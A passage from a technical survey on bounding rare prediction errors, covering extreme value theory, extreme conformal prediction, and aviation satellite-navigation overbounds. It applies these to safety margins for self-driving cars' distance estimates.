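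The bias can make the bound too low even with unlimited data. Suppose the errors are normal with a σ of 0.5 m and the threshold is the 95% quantile, 0.98 m. A generalised Pareto distribution with the same mean and variance as the excesses has a ξ of −0.11 instead of the limit of zero, which implies that no error can exceed 2.86 m. Its bound for a δ of one in a million is 2.30 m, but about four errors in a million exceed that. For Student-t errors with ν = 3, a generalised Pareto distribution that matches the tail's level, slope and curvature has a ξ of 0.26 at the 95% quantile, 0.31 at the 99% quantile and 0.33 at the 99.9% quantile, close to the limit of 1/3.

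Errors from several sources make the threshold harder to choose. In the earlier mixture, 1% of errors come from a much wider distribution. These make up 17% of the errors above the 95% quantile and 76% of those above the 99% quantile, so a tail fitted from the lower threshold mostly describes ordinary errors. A designer can refit the tail at a range of thresholds and look for a region where ξ stays roughly constant, but the estimates fluctuate anyway when few errors exceed the threshold.

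### Extreme quantile regression

A single fitted tail gives the same bound for every input, in fog as in clear weather. Extreme quantile regression makes the threshold u(x), the scale s(x) and sometimes the shape ξ(x) depend on the input x. A standard quantile regression first estimates u(x) as a moderately high quantile, such as the 90% quantile. A second model then learns the scale and shape from the errors above u(x), and the formula for B gives the far quantile at each input. The learned functions interpolate between inputs, and the generalised Pareto distribution extrapolates to larger errors.

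The second model can be a random forest, boosted decision trees or a neural network. Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, use a network that takes u(x) as an extra input. To make training more stable, they also replace s and ξ with an equivalent pair of parameters whose estimates depend less on each other.

The method was demonstrated on floods of the river Aare in Bern. The network was trained on data from 1930 to 1958 and forecast the distribution of the next day's flow from upstream flow and rainfall. In August 2005, the river exceeded its 100-year level, the flow it should exceed on average once in 100 years. The day before this first happened, the network forecast a probability of about 2.5% that it would, which is 920 times the long-run value of 1 in 36,500 per day.

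An estimate of a far quantile that is correct on average still tends to be unsafe as a bound. Suppose the tail is exponential with a scale of 0.3 m. A bound 0.3 m too low multiplies the exceedance probability by 2.7, and a bound 0.3 m too high divides it by 2.7. If both mistakes are equally likely, the average exceedance probability is about 1.5δ rather than δ.

### Extreme conformal prediction

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) adds a safety margin for the uncertainty in estimating a far quantile. The method starts from the same kinds of held-out scores as split conformal prediction, such as how far the true value lies above a predicted quantile, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest ones. It then uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the far quantile of these scores, rather than the estimate itself.

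Two things can now go wrong: the new score may exceed the true quantile, or the confidence interval may lie below it. The method therefore splits δ into δ₁ for the first and δ₂ for the second, with

(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) ≥ 1 − δ.

Setting both to δ/2 satisfies this condition. Let q be the true 1 − δ₁ quantile of the scores, U the upper end of a valid 1 − δ₂ confidence interval for q, and S the new score. If S ≤ q and q ≤ U, then S ≤ U. Because U depends only on the calibration data, it is independent of S, so

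P(S ≤ U) ≥ P(S ≤ q) · P(q ≤ U) ≥ (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof requires the new score to be independent of the calibration set. Ordinary conformal prediction requires only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition. The proof uses only the upper end of the interval, so a one-sided interval is enough.

The margin is large because δ₂ has to be as small as δ₁. For a δ of 1 in 10,000, the method needs a 99.995% confidence interval for the 99.995% quantile. In the car example with ξ = 0.3 and 500 exceedances, a normal approximation puts the upper end of that interval at about 14 m, compared with 6.5 m for the plain fit. With 50 exceedances, the upper end is about 28 m.

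An ordinary 95% interval is inadequate for bounding the probability of a rare event. Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, point out that a cautious calculation must count in full the 5% chance that the estimate fails, which is larger than the probability of the rare event itself.

Pasche and colleagues compare three kinds of interval:

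- The delta method uses the normal approximation and gives an interval symmetric around the estimate. This is unrealistic for a far quantile, which is more likely to be much larger than estimated than much smaller.
- The bootstrap refits the tail to many random resamples of the scores and takes a high percentile of the resulting quantiles.
- The profile likelihood method tries each candidate value of the quantile, finds the best fit with that value, and keeps the candidates whose fit is not much worse than the best overall. It usually gives the largest upper end.

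### Simulations

Pasche and colleagues tested these intervals on artificial data with ten inputs, two of which determined the size of the noise. In the heavy-tailed version, the noise was Student-t, with a tail index that varied with the input between about 3 and 10. The calibration sets contained 1,000, 3,163 or 10,000 points, δ ranged from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, and the threshold was the 95% quantile of the scores. They repeated each setting 100 times.

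The plain fit covered too few values on average when the calibration set was small and δ was low. When the scores came from the true quantiles, the profile likelihood intervals reached the target coverage on average in every setting. The bootstrap and the delta method fell slightly short at the lowest values of δ.

With a neural network's predicted quantiles, the profile likelihood method's coverage fell slightly short of the target in one setting, at a δ of 10⁻⁵ with 10,000 calibration points. The method still worked with a deliberately poor linear model, because the model's large errors also appeared in the calibration scores. With normal noise and the true quantiles, all three intervals were wider than necessary.

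The profile likelihood calculation failed to produce a number in 85% of the repetitions with 1,000 points and the lowest δ, where only 50 scores lay above the threshold. With 3,163 points the failure rate was at most 2%, and with 10,000 it was zero. Pasche and colleagues recommend changing the threshold slightly or using the bootstrap when the calculation fails. The bootstrap is a weak substitute because it tends to give too little coverage at a low δ, where the failures are most common.

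### Floods of the Aare

Pasche and colleagues also tested the method on the Aare's daily flow. They trained several quantile models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated the bounds on the next ten years, and tested them on the following 38. Because floods are more common in late spring and summer, they gave more weight to calibration scores from the same time of year as the day being predicted.

The models' own quantiles were mostly too low. Ordinary conformal prediction helped at a δ of 20% or 10%, made coverage worse at somewhat smaller values, and gave infinite bounds at the two smallest values. The extreme version always gave finite bounds, and for every model the river exceeded them at a rate below δ. At a δ of 0.1%, these bounds were not much larger than the ordinary conformal bounds, and in some seasons were smaller. Across calibration periods of 3 to 15 years, coverage fell short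 in a few cases.

At the smallest δ, 1 in 10,000, this is weak evidence, because a correct bound would be exceeded only 1.4 times on average in 38 years. If the true exceedance rate were twice δ, there would still be at most one exceedance almost a quarter of the time, treating the days as independent. The results for δ between 0.1% and 5% are more informative, because the expected number of exceedances runs from about 14 to several hundred.

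### Extrapolation compared with counting

Ahn and colleagues question whether extrapolation saves data. Counting exceedances requires about 480/p independent samples to estimate an exceedance probability p to within 10% with 95% confidence, or 480 million samples when p is one in a million. They simulated data that followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, with ξ = 0.5, and found that counting needed fewer samples than fitting a tail for probabilities of about one in a million or higher.

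That result depends heavily on how they estimated ξ. They used a version of the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the largest values relative to a cut-off. It suits pure power laws but converges slowly for other generalised Pareto data. By the usual large-sample formula, maximum likelihood would need about 430,000 samples, or about 5 million if the fit uses only the largest 5%.

A more serious problem appeared in a second experiment, which used a density proportional to (ln(1 + x)/(1 + x))³, whose tail approaches a power law very slowly. For a probability of about one in a million, the fitted tail missed the 10% target at every threshold tried, even with more than a billion samples. Counting would have reached the target with half as many samples.

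A designer usually needs less accuracy than this. At a tail index of 2, a 10% error in the probability changes the bound by about 5%, and a factor of two changes it by about 40%. Counting also cannot estimate probabilities too small to observe in the data. Ahn and colleagues' results are therefore good reason to prefer counting where data are plentiful, and to distrust an extrapolated probability quoted to two digits.

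### When the tail does not continue

Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, the extreme version has no guarantee for a finite data set. Its proof requires a valid confidence interval, but the standard intervals are only approximately valid, and the approximation improves as the number of exceedances grows and the threshold rises. Pasche and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off, because no finite-sample bound on quantiles beyond the data is possible without further assumptions.

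The confidence interval also covers only uncertainty about ξ and s, so it doesn't account for a different kind of error. Suppose the car's errors are normal with a σ of 0.5 m, except that one prediction in 10,000 gives the distance to the wrong vehicle and is off by 20 m. Nine out of ten calibration sets of 1,000 errors will contain none of these 20 m errors. For a δ of 1 in 100,000, a fit to one of those nine sets will give a bound of a few metres, and errors will exceed it at least ten times as often as δ allows. A wider confidence interval would help only if it reached 20 m.

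Extrapolation is more plausible when large and moderate values have the same cause. Heavy rain and snowmelt produce both moderate and extreme flows in the river Aare. In distance estimation, however, pixel noise causes the ordinary errors and wrong matches cause the large ones. These causes have little in common, so the size of ordinary errors gives almost no information about how often the software follows the wrong vehicle.

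The tail changed even for the river. Pasche and Engelke mention a structural break in the 1990s with no clear cause, and the later study excludes all data after 1999 because of a major shift in the distribution. A car's error distribution could also change after a software update or a change of camera.

### Uses on perception and trajectory errors

The work closest to the car's problem addresses a master's-level engineering problem in robotics, bounding the errors of a system that estimates its own position and motion. Majal (2025), in *Quantifying Estimation Errors in Robust Vision-Based Control*, used extreme value theory to bound the errors of a Kalman filter and of a neural network that estimates motion from a camera and inertial sensors. In simulations, errors on unseen data never exceeded the bounds. By the rule of three, the number of independent trials limits how small a δ such a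 result can support. A bound that is far too large would also pass this test. *Risk Estimation for Perception Failures in Automated Driving*, a student thesis, compared several extreme value models for the mistakes of an object detector in a driving simulator.

Researchers in trajectory prediction mostly try to shrink the tail of the errors. Kozerawski, Sharan and Yu (2022), in *Taming the Long Tail of Deep Probabilistic Forecasting*, fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to a model's errors and used it to give difficult examples more weight in training. On electricity demand, one version of this method lowered the 99% quantile of the errors by 20% and the largest error by 17%, while the average error barely changed. They also found that a neural network's errors on a sine wave had a long tail, although the data did not. Retraining changes the errors, so any bound based on the old tail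 has to be recalculated from a new fit.

*Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) reports an observed 99.9% quantile of the error without extrapolating. For a pretrained model, this quantile was 10.04, about 27 times the average error of 0.374, even though the error is measured only on the best of six predicted paths.

In vehicle safety, researchers have mainly extrapolated from near-collisions to collisions. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (2017) evaluated this approach on a 250,000 km field test, and *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies it to field data from Volvo cars, using several criteria at once to choose the threshold. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* found that changing the measure of closeness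 to a collision significantly altered the conclusions. The measurements in these studies include the driver's or the software's reaction, so the fitted tails cannot bound the error of a distance estimate.

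## Conservative error distributions from aviation navigation

An aircraft that lands by satellite navigation needs a bound on its position error at a δ of about one in 10 million. Aviation engineers cannot use recorded errors to confirm a fitted tail that far out, so they replace the real error distribution with a deliberately pessimistic one. This distribution, called an overbound, is simpler and has tails at least as heavy, and engineers use it for all further calculations.

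### From range errors to a protection level

A satellite receiver measures its distance, or range, to each satellite from the travel time of a radio signal, and computes its position from all the ranges together. For small errors this calculation is linear, so the vertical position error is a weighted sum of the N range errors:

e = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_N·ε_N.

The receiver does not know e, so it computes a protection level, a number that |e| should exceed with probability at most δ, and compares it with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the manoeuvre. For the vertical error in a precision approach, *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a δ of 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ and an alert limit of 35 m. If the protection level is 40 m, the pilot cannot use the system for that approach, even if the actual error is 1 m. The protection level must be high enough to keep the aircraft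 safe, but raising it further can make the system unavailable.

Position error is a weighted sum of range errors, and the weights change as the satellites move. Engineers therefore bound each range error and derive a bound on the sum, rather than taking a quantile of collected position errors. Knowing a quantile of each range error is not enough to derive that bound, since the 99% quantiles of two errors do not determine the 99% quantile of their sum. Data are also scarce, and according to the trade magazine Inside GNSS, engineers know much less about errors at probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ than about ordinary accuracy.

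### The overbound and its inequalities

Let F(x) be the probability that the real error is at most x, and G(x) the same probability for the overbound. DeCleene's definition from 2000 requires

G(x) ≥ F(x) wherever F(x) ≤ ½, and G(x) ≤ F(x) wherever F(x) > ½.

The overbound thus gives at least as much probability as the actual error distribution to values beyond any point in either tail. If errors are symmetric about zero, the probability of an absolute error larger than x is at least as high under the overbound as under the actual distribution, for every x.

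The usual overbound is a Gaussian. A weighted sum of independent normal errors is also normal, with variance Σw²σ², so the receiver can compute a protection level from one σ per satellite. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Gaussian also suits systems that broadcast error parameters over a narrow radio channel.

Bounding each error does not automatically bound the sum. Suppose one range error is zero 99% of the time and otherwise exactly 20 m, with either sign equally likely. A second error is always zero, but a cautious designer models it as normal with a σ of 1 m. The total is off by at least 20 m 1% of the time, but the designer calculates only 0.5%, because half of the time the assumed normal error brings the total back below 20 m.

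This happens because the first error's distribution has separate peaks at ±20 m. DeCleene proved that overbounds carry over to sums if the errors are independent and all the distributions, real and assumed, are symmetric about zero with a single peak. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Reduction for Linear Error Propagation*, give a short proof. Let D(u) be the overbound's probability of an absolute error above u minus the real one, which is never negative. Now add an independent error with density h to both. The two probabilities that the total exceeds x in absolute value differ by

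∫ [h(x − u) − h(x + u)] · D(u) du, for u from 0 to infinity.

A symmetric density with a single peak at zero is at least as high at x − u as at x + u, because x − u is closer to zero, so the difference is never negative. The designer can replace the errors with their overbounds one at a time, and the computed risk never falls below the true risk.

### Skewed and biased errors

Real range errors are often skewed, biased or both. For example, a signal that bounces off a building travels farther than a direct one. Rife and colleagues bounded such errors with two distributions instead of one. For every x, the left bound L satisfies L(x) ≥ F(x) and the right bound R satisfies R(x) ≤ F(x).

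These paired bounds carry over to sums without requiring symmetry. Each real error can be matched with the value at the same percentile of its left bound, which is never larger, so the sum of the matched values never exceeds the sum of the real errors. If the errors are independent, so are the matched values, and adding the left bounds as independent variables gives a valid left bound on the total.

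The drawback is that L must be at least as large as F over the whole range, including the side that is irrelevant to safety. Yan, Zhong and Hsu (2025), in *Principal Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed Error Bounding*, note that this inflates the standard deviation or the bias. A bias is particularly harmful because it does not shrink when a receiver averages several errors. A Gaussian left bound is impossible for a finite data set, because F equals 1 above the largest recorded error and a Gaussian's cumulative probability is always below 1.

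Blanch and colleagues relaxed this requirement in 2018 with a two-step method. The first step finds an intermediate distribution M that is symmetric with a single peak and satisfies F(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · M(x), where ε is a small number called the excess mass. The second step fits a Gaussian that dominates only the left half of M. The right bound follows in the same way. With an ε of 0.0025, M needs to reach only 99.75% at the largest error. For a sum of n errors, the computed risk must be multiplied by (1 + ε)ⁿ, which is 1.025 for ten errors. Blanch (2021) later turned the search for M into a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably.

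### What propagation through the sum saves

Instead of using an overbound, one can split the risk among the errors. If each of ten errors exceeds its bound with probability δ/10, then the probability that at least one does is at most δ, so the sum of the bounds covers the sum of the errors with probability at least 1 − δ.

*Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for the mean of n errors. An example is the mean of ten independent errors, each with a zero-mean Gaussian overbound of standard deviation σ, at a one-sided δ of 1 in 1,000.

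- **With overbounds**, the mean has a standard deviation of σ/√10 and the bound is 3.09σ/√10, or 0.98σ.
- **With split risk**, each error needs its 1-in-10,000 quantile, 3.72σ, and the mean of ten such bounds is also 3.72σ.

For ten distance errors with a σ of 0.5 m, the bounds are 0.49 m and 1.86 m.

The saving depends entirely on the errors being independent. If all ten errors were identical, their mean would exceed 0.98σ about 16% of the time instead of 0.1%, while the split-risk bound would still hold. This matters for vehicle sensors because fog can make several of them fail at once. Liu and colleagues left conformal methods out of their experiments because combining conformal intervals usually means splitting the risk. That is reasonable when the weights keep changing, but a system that always combines its errors in the same way can calibrate a conformal bound directly on the total.

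### Why heavy tails inflate a Gaussian overbound

A Gaussian tail with any standard deviation s eventually falls below any power-law tail, so no Gaussian strictly overbounds power-law errors. Engineers instead enlarge s until the Gaussian covers the range that matters. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* describes DeCleene's aim as bounding the errors up to a quantile that depends on the required risk.

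For Student-t errors with ν = 3, s has to be 2.3 times the true σ to cover errors down to a probability of one in a thousand, 15 times to cover one in a million, and about 123 times to cover one in a billion. With the car's σ of 0.5 m, the one-in-a-billion overbound would have a standard deviation of 61 m.

A partial overbound can still be used for a sum if errors outside the range it covers are rare enough. If each of N symmetric, single-peaked errors falls outside that range with probability at most η, the total exceeds its protection level with probability at most δ + Nη. With ten satellites and a δ of 10⁻⁷, η has to be well below 10⁻⁸, so the overbound has to hold at smaller probabilities than the protection level does.

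Inflation also makes ordinary errors look much larger than they are. Three recent constructions reduce this exaggeration by giving the overbound a narrow core and a wide tail.

### The principal Gaussian overbound

This method starts by fitting the errors with a mixture of two zero-mean normal distributions, a narrow one with density f₁ and weight p, and a wide one with density f₂ and weight 1 − p. It then finds the distance r from zero at which the dominant component changes. As Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Detector for Faulty GNSS Measurements Detection With Non-Gaussian Noises*, give it, the overbound has the density

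p · f₁(x) + c for |x| ≤ r, and (1 + k) · (1 − p) · f₂(x) for |x| > r.

The constant c raises the core, and the factor 1 + k raises the tail. Yan, Zhong and Hsu (2024), in *Bounding the Heavy-tailed DGNSS Error by Leveraging Membership Weights Analysis*, prove that the resulting distribution is symmetric with a single peak, so the bound also holds for sums of suitable errors. Li and colleagues object that the method assumes zero-mean errors, which are unusual in practice.

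In the *Jackknife ARAIM* study, Yan and colleagues measured the gain by simulating 288 places on Earth at 144 times of day. They took the satellites' orbit and clock errors from three years of data. An approach counts as available when the vertical protection level is below 35 m.

| Satellites | Overbound | 99.5% quantile of the protection level in most places | Share of the Earth with at least 95% availability |
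|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gaussian | above 50 m | 15% |
| GPS | Principal Gaussian | below 45 m | 89% |
| GPS and Galileo | Gaussian | above 60 m | 0% |
| GPS and Galileo | Principal Gaussian | below 40 m | 63% |

With Gaussian overbounds, adding the European Galileo satellites made the protection levels worse, even though the receiver had more measurements. Galileo's orbit and clock errors have heavy tails, and a Gaussian overbound needs a very large σ to cover them. Earlier studies had found worldwide availability with both systems, but they assumed much smaller errors. Even with the better overbound, the service met its 99.5% availability requirement over only 8% of the Earth with GPS alone and 4% with both systems.

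The simulation is good evidence about availability but weak evidence about safety, because its 41,472 combinations of place and time are too few to test a risk of one in 10 million.

A tighter overbound also helps a receiver detect faults, because the receiver can flag smaller discrepancies. In their detector study, Yan and colleagues replayed a GPS satellite's clock failure that began at 15:02:30 on 28 January 2023. The detector raised an alarm at 15:03 with the principal Gaussian overbound and at 15:12 with the Gaussian overbound. It later missed the fault for most of an hour even with the tighter overbound.

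### The Cauchy–Gaussian overbound

In January 2026, Li and colleagues proposed using a Cauchy distribution (the Student-t with ν = 1) for the core and a Gaussian for the tails. Because so much of the Cauchy's probability lies far out, a narrow one can bound the errors' tail while staying close to the ordinary errors near zero. Far from zero, its tail is much too heavy, and the Gaussian overbound is tighter.

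For symmetric errors, the method finds the narrowest Cauchy and the narrowest Gaussian that each bound the errors, and uses whichever gives the smaller tail probability at each point. Switching from one distribution to the other makes the density jump upwards, which creates a second peak. The method removes this peak by keeping the density constant around the switch, so DeCleene's result applies again.

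Li and colleagues illustrate this with errors of which 90% have a standard deviation of 1 m and 10% have a standard deviation of 10 m. Their Gaussian overbound has a standard deviation of 8.72 m, compared with 3.3 m for the errors as a whole. The combined overbound follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.83 m out to 12.8 m and the Gaussian beyond 22.6 m. In a simulated day of positioning with a δ of 10⁻⁹, the combined overbound lowered the vertical protection level by 15% on average, and by 7% to 26% at individual times.

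However, the 8.72 m Gaussian is not an overbound for that mixture. A Gaussian overbound needs a standard deviation of at least 10 m, because the wide component dominates the extreme tail. The fitted Gaussian falls below the true tail beyond about 37 m. For a single error and a δ of 10⁻⁹, it gives a bound of 53 m instead of the correct 57 m. A sum of several errors may still stay within its protection level, since the wide component rarely affects all of them at once. But the example shows that a bound can look valid over the observed range and still fail at the δ for which engineers use it.

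Skewed errors need paired bounds. A pure Cauchy bound works badly for them because its heavy tail on the harmless side shifts the whole bound outwards, by 24 m in one example. Li and colleagues therefore give that side a Gaussian tail, which reduces the shift to 4 cm. They then combine this bound with a paired Gaussian to tighten the far tail on the dangerous side. The bounds carry over to sums without requiring symmetry.

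They tested the paired version on an hour of satellite measurements from a street in Hong Kong. The protection level was 48% lower on average than with the two-step Gaussian and 21% lower than with an earlier non-Gaussian overbound, and the position error never exceeded it. But they fitted the bounds to 4,562 errors and computed protection levels for a δ of 10⁻⁹. At probabilities between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in a billion, the bound relies on the assumption that the tail is no heavier than the fitted Gaussian's.

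### Safe mixture reduction

Mixtures of normal distributions describe a narrow core and a wide tail well, but the number of components multiplies when errors are added. If each of 12 errors has three components, the exact distribution of their sum has 3¹², or 531,441, components. Yan and colleagues (November 2026) reduce the mixture to two components after each addition without making the tail lighter.

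Let T_s(x) be the probability that a normal error with standard deviation s exceeds x in absolute value, and let x₀ be the exact protection level of the current mixture. The method keeps the mixture's largest standard deviation, b, and chooses a smaller one, a, and a weight p so that

(1 − p) · T_a(x₀) + p · T_b(x₀) = δ

and the tail has the same slope at x₀ as before. The paper proves that exactly one such pair exists, that the new tail is at least as heavy as the old one at every x, and that this order survives all later additions. The protection level is exact immediately after each reduction. But the tail is heavier everywhere else, and the next addition mixes that excess into the total, so the final protection level is usually too high.

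In 48 synthetic cases, the final protection level was between 1.0008 and 2.23 times the exact one. For 12 errors, the calculation took 8.7 ms, compared with 167 ms for the exact calculation, but the exact calculation was faster for two to eight errors. In one case with a δ of 10⁻⁷, each error followed a Gaussian mixture with 99% of its weight at a σ of 1 m, almost all the rest at 3 m, and one part in 100 million at 12 m. The exact protection level was 29 m, and the reduced mixture gave 37 m. A single Gaussian gave 270 m, because strict dominance requires it to use the largest σ, however small that component's weight.

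The method takes the mixtures as given and requires independent, zero-mean errors. If a mixture understates the tail of the real errors, the reduction preserves most of that understatement.

### An overbound that depends on the input

All these overbounds describe a fixed set of errors, so a receiver in an open field may get the same bound as one between tall buildings. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to output the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian overbound for each input, with separate bounds for the two sides of the error distribution.

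For the left bound, the training loss adds three terms:

1. A weighted pinball loss for 100 quantiles. At the 1% level the weight is about 25 times that of the median, so the tails matter more in training.
2. A penalty on the distance between the estimated quantiles below the median and those of the Gaussian, which keeps the bound tight.
3. A penalty for quantiles in the wrong order.

The network computes each quantile as μ_τ + σ · z(kτ/(1 + ε)), where τ is the quantile's level, z is the standard normal quantile function and k is between 1 and 1 + ε. Each level has its own μ_τ, but all levels share the same σ and k. The bound uses the smallest μ_τ as its mean, so with the allowance for ε it cannot lie above any of the estimated quantiles. To offset the effect of the distance penalty, training uses target levels 0.2% lower than the nominal ones. The method then trains five networks and uses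 the most conservative one on each side.

The distance penalty matters most for sums of errors. In the first test, removing it barely changed the left limit for one error, from −11.1 to −11.0, but moved the limit for the mean of ten errors from −5.2 to −8.7. Training without the penalty had produced a large bias and a small σ, and averaging does not reduce a bias.

Liu and colleagues tested the loss on 300,000 samples from each of three mixtures of normal distributions, without a neural network, and then on three kinds of real satellite error. The table gives the distance between the lower and upper protection levels, each at a δ of 1 in 1,000, as a percentage of the distance with the two-step method. "True" is the value from the actual distribution, where known.

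| Errors | One error: learned | One error: true | Mean of ten: learned | Mean of ten: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with a mean of zero | 93% | 77% | 82% | 58% |
| Mixture with a negative mean | 93% | 81% | 76% | 51% |
| Mixture with a positive mean | 88% | 81% | 76% | 50% |
| Delay from moisture in the air | 94% | 85% | 90% | 66% |
| Signal reflections in city streets | 17% | – | 21% | – |
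| Ionospheric delay in magnetic storms | 9% | – | 14% | – |

The large gains in the last two rows come mostly from the inputs. In those rows, the network received information such as the satellite's elevation and signal strength, or how well the surrounding stations covered the location, while the two-step method used one distribution for all conditions. In the first four rows, where the main difference is the shape of the bound, the reduction for a single error is 6% to 12%. The method that satellite systems already use for the ionosphere is a fairer comparison because it also depends on the inputs. The learned interval was about 70% narrower than that method's interval for a single error and about 49% narrower for the mean of ten.

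The guarantee covers only the quantiles on the training grid, and only if the network estimates them correctly for the given input. Liu and colleagues prove that it also holds at the levels between grid points if the bound keeps a large enough margin at every grid point. For roughly normal errors and a spacing of one percentage point, that margin is about 0.75σ. This extension holds only down to a lowest level, which the designer has to choose.

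With 100 evenly spaced levels, the outermost quantile is at about 1%. The table's 0.1% protection levels lie beyond it, where the bound depends on the Gaussian shape. The bound fails for the mixture with a negative mean, whose widest component has a σ of 4, while the learned right bound has a σ of only 3.54. Beyond about 13, a value that roughly one in 5,000 samples exceeds, the bound gives too little probability. Samples exceed its one-in-10-million limit about four times as often as the bound states.

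That mixture is strictly light-tailed, and a power law would be far worse. Suppose the car's errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A zero-mean Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.56 m bounds them at every level from 1% to the median, so it could satisfy the whole grid. For δ = 0.1%, its one-sided bound is 1.74 m, but overestimates of the gap exceed that 0.46% of the time. For a δ of one in 10 million, the bound is 2.9 m, and overestimates exceed it about once in 1,000 predictions, which is 10,000 times as often as δ allows.

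## Consequences for self-driving cars

The planner is the software that chooses a self-driving car's path and speed. It uses an estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. The error bound determines how much of that estimated distance the car can safely use.

### From an error bound to a safety margin

Suppose the car needs d metres to stop. A chance constraint is a limit on the probability of an unsafe outcome, here

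P(true gap < d) ≤ δ.

The true gap is the estimate ŷ plus the error e. Suppose the estimate exceeds the true gap by more than B with probability at most δ, so that P(e < −B) ≤ δ. Unless such an overestimate occurs, the constraint holds whenever ŷ − B ≥ d. The planner can therefore subtract the safety margin B from the estimate and treat the result as the true gap.

For a δ of one in a million and a σ of 0.5 m, the bounds on errors in either direction were 2.45 m for normal errors and 38 m for Student-t errors with ν = 3. Only overestimates matter here, so the margins fall to 2.4 m and 30 m. The table gives the highest speed from which the car can still stop behind a stationary vehicle, assuming a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s².

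| Estimated gap | Speed with the normal margin | Speed with the Student-t margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 43 km/h | 0 |
| 30 m | 56 km/h | 1 km/h |
| 50 m | 76 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 100 m | 113 km/h | 94 km/h |

A car that kept a safety margin based on the Student-t distribution could never join a queue of traffic. A margin based on the normal distribution lets it drive much as a person would, but is far too small if the car's prediction errors follow the Student-t distribution.

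Margins must be larger if δ is to limit the probability of failure over a whole plan rather than at a single time step. For a ten-second plan of 100 steps, the simplest method allows each step a failure probability of δ/100. This increases the normal margin from 2.4 m to 2.8 m, and the Student-t margin from 30 m to 138 m. These margins are larger than necessary when one bad estimate affects the whole plan, because the method counts the same failure up to 100 times.

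A chance constraint also does not account for how bad a violation is. Suppose one path has a 0.9% chance of a collision at 5 km/h, and another has the same chance of a collision at 60 km/h. Both satisfy a limit of 1%. A planner that minimises the expected shortfall of the impact speed would prefer the first path, because its worst 1% of outcomes average 4.5 km/h, compared with 54 km/h for the second.

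Expected shortfall makes the car even more cautious when it is applied to the distance error. For Student-t errors with ν = 3, it is 1.5 times the quantile, or 45 m instead of 30 m. Applying it to impact speed avoids part of the heavy-tail problem, because a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot hit a stationary lorry faster than that, however wrong its distance estimate is. The loss then has a known maximum, which most of the guarantees for expected shortfall require, but the designer still has to know how often the collisions happen.

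### The cost of too much caution

Heavy tails usually affect underestimates of the gap as well. With the Student-t errors, the software underestimates the gap by more than 10 m about once an hour, and a planner that acts on such an estimate may brake hard unnecessarily.

Needless braking has injured people. In April 2024, two motorcycles ran into test cars from the robotaxi company Zoox within four days, after the cars braked unnecessarily hard. In one case the software was reacting to a cyclist alongside, and in the other it wrongly predicted a collision with the motorcycle. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that hard braking by Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Another robotaxi company, Cruise (2024), identified eight collisions that may have been related to unexpected braking, although it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion.

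Stopping altogether is not always safe, because it can move the risk to other people. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes robotaxis that stopped because they could not handle a situation safely and then obstructed emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference with its work, though none definitely led to an injury.

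### Ways to reduce the margin

A vehicle cannot brake harder than its tyres allow. If the limit is 8 m/s², a prediction that assumes constant speed overestimates the distance a vehicle will travel by at most 1 m after half a second, 4 m after one second and 16 m after two. These error bounds hold for any distribution of driver behaviour, unless the vehicle hits something. They are a reason to keep predictions short and replan often.

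Physical limits help less with the current distance. If two vehicles approach each other at up to 30 m/s, the gap changes by at most 3 m between estimates. A sudden jump of 20 m could come from an error or from a motorcycle cutting in, and a filter that discards every jump would also discard the correct estimate of the distance to the motorcycle.

Slowing down shortens a car's stopping distance, so the same margin does less harm. A car that slows only when it is uncertain needs a σ that rises when errors do. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (Kose, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) added a training penalty for predictions that are confident and wrong, or uncertain and right. On a large set of vehicle trajectories, this raised the correlation between uncertainty and error by 17% and 19% for two models. That helps a planner identify unreliable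 predictions, but it does not bound the error, because the method uses average errors and the models output normal distributions.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) recommends splitting the software into two parts. A "doer", which may use machine learning, drives the car. A simpler "checker" tests whether the car is still within a region known to be safe and, if it is not, triggers a safety response such as a fallback manoeuvre. Only the checker has to meet the strict safety target.

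The division between doer and checker relaxes the requirements for the doer's predictions, but the checker also needs the position of the vehicle ahead. If both programs use the same distance estimate, a 20 m overestimate affects both. Koopman's diagram of the whole system has question marks where the safety method for machine-learned perception should be.

Robotaxi companies also use people as a fallback. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that remote assistance is essential for unusual situations but works only under four conditions. The car must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the scene, there must be enough time and control to resolve the situation, and the assistant's own mistakes must be rare enough. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 139 m in ten seconds, so an assistant can help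 a stopped car but cannot correct a distance error in moving traffic. The first condition requires uncertainty realism, because the car will not request help if its model outputs a small σ for a large error.

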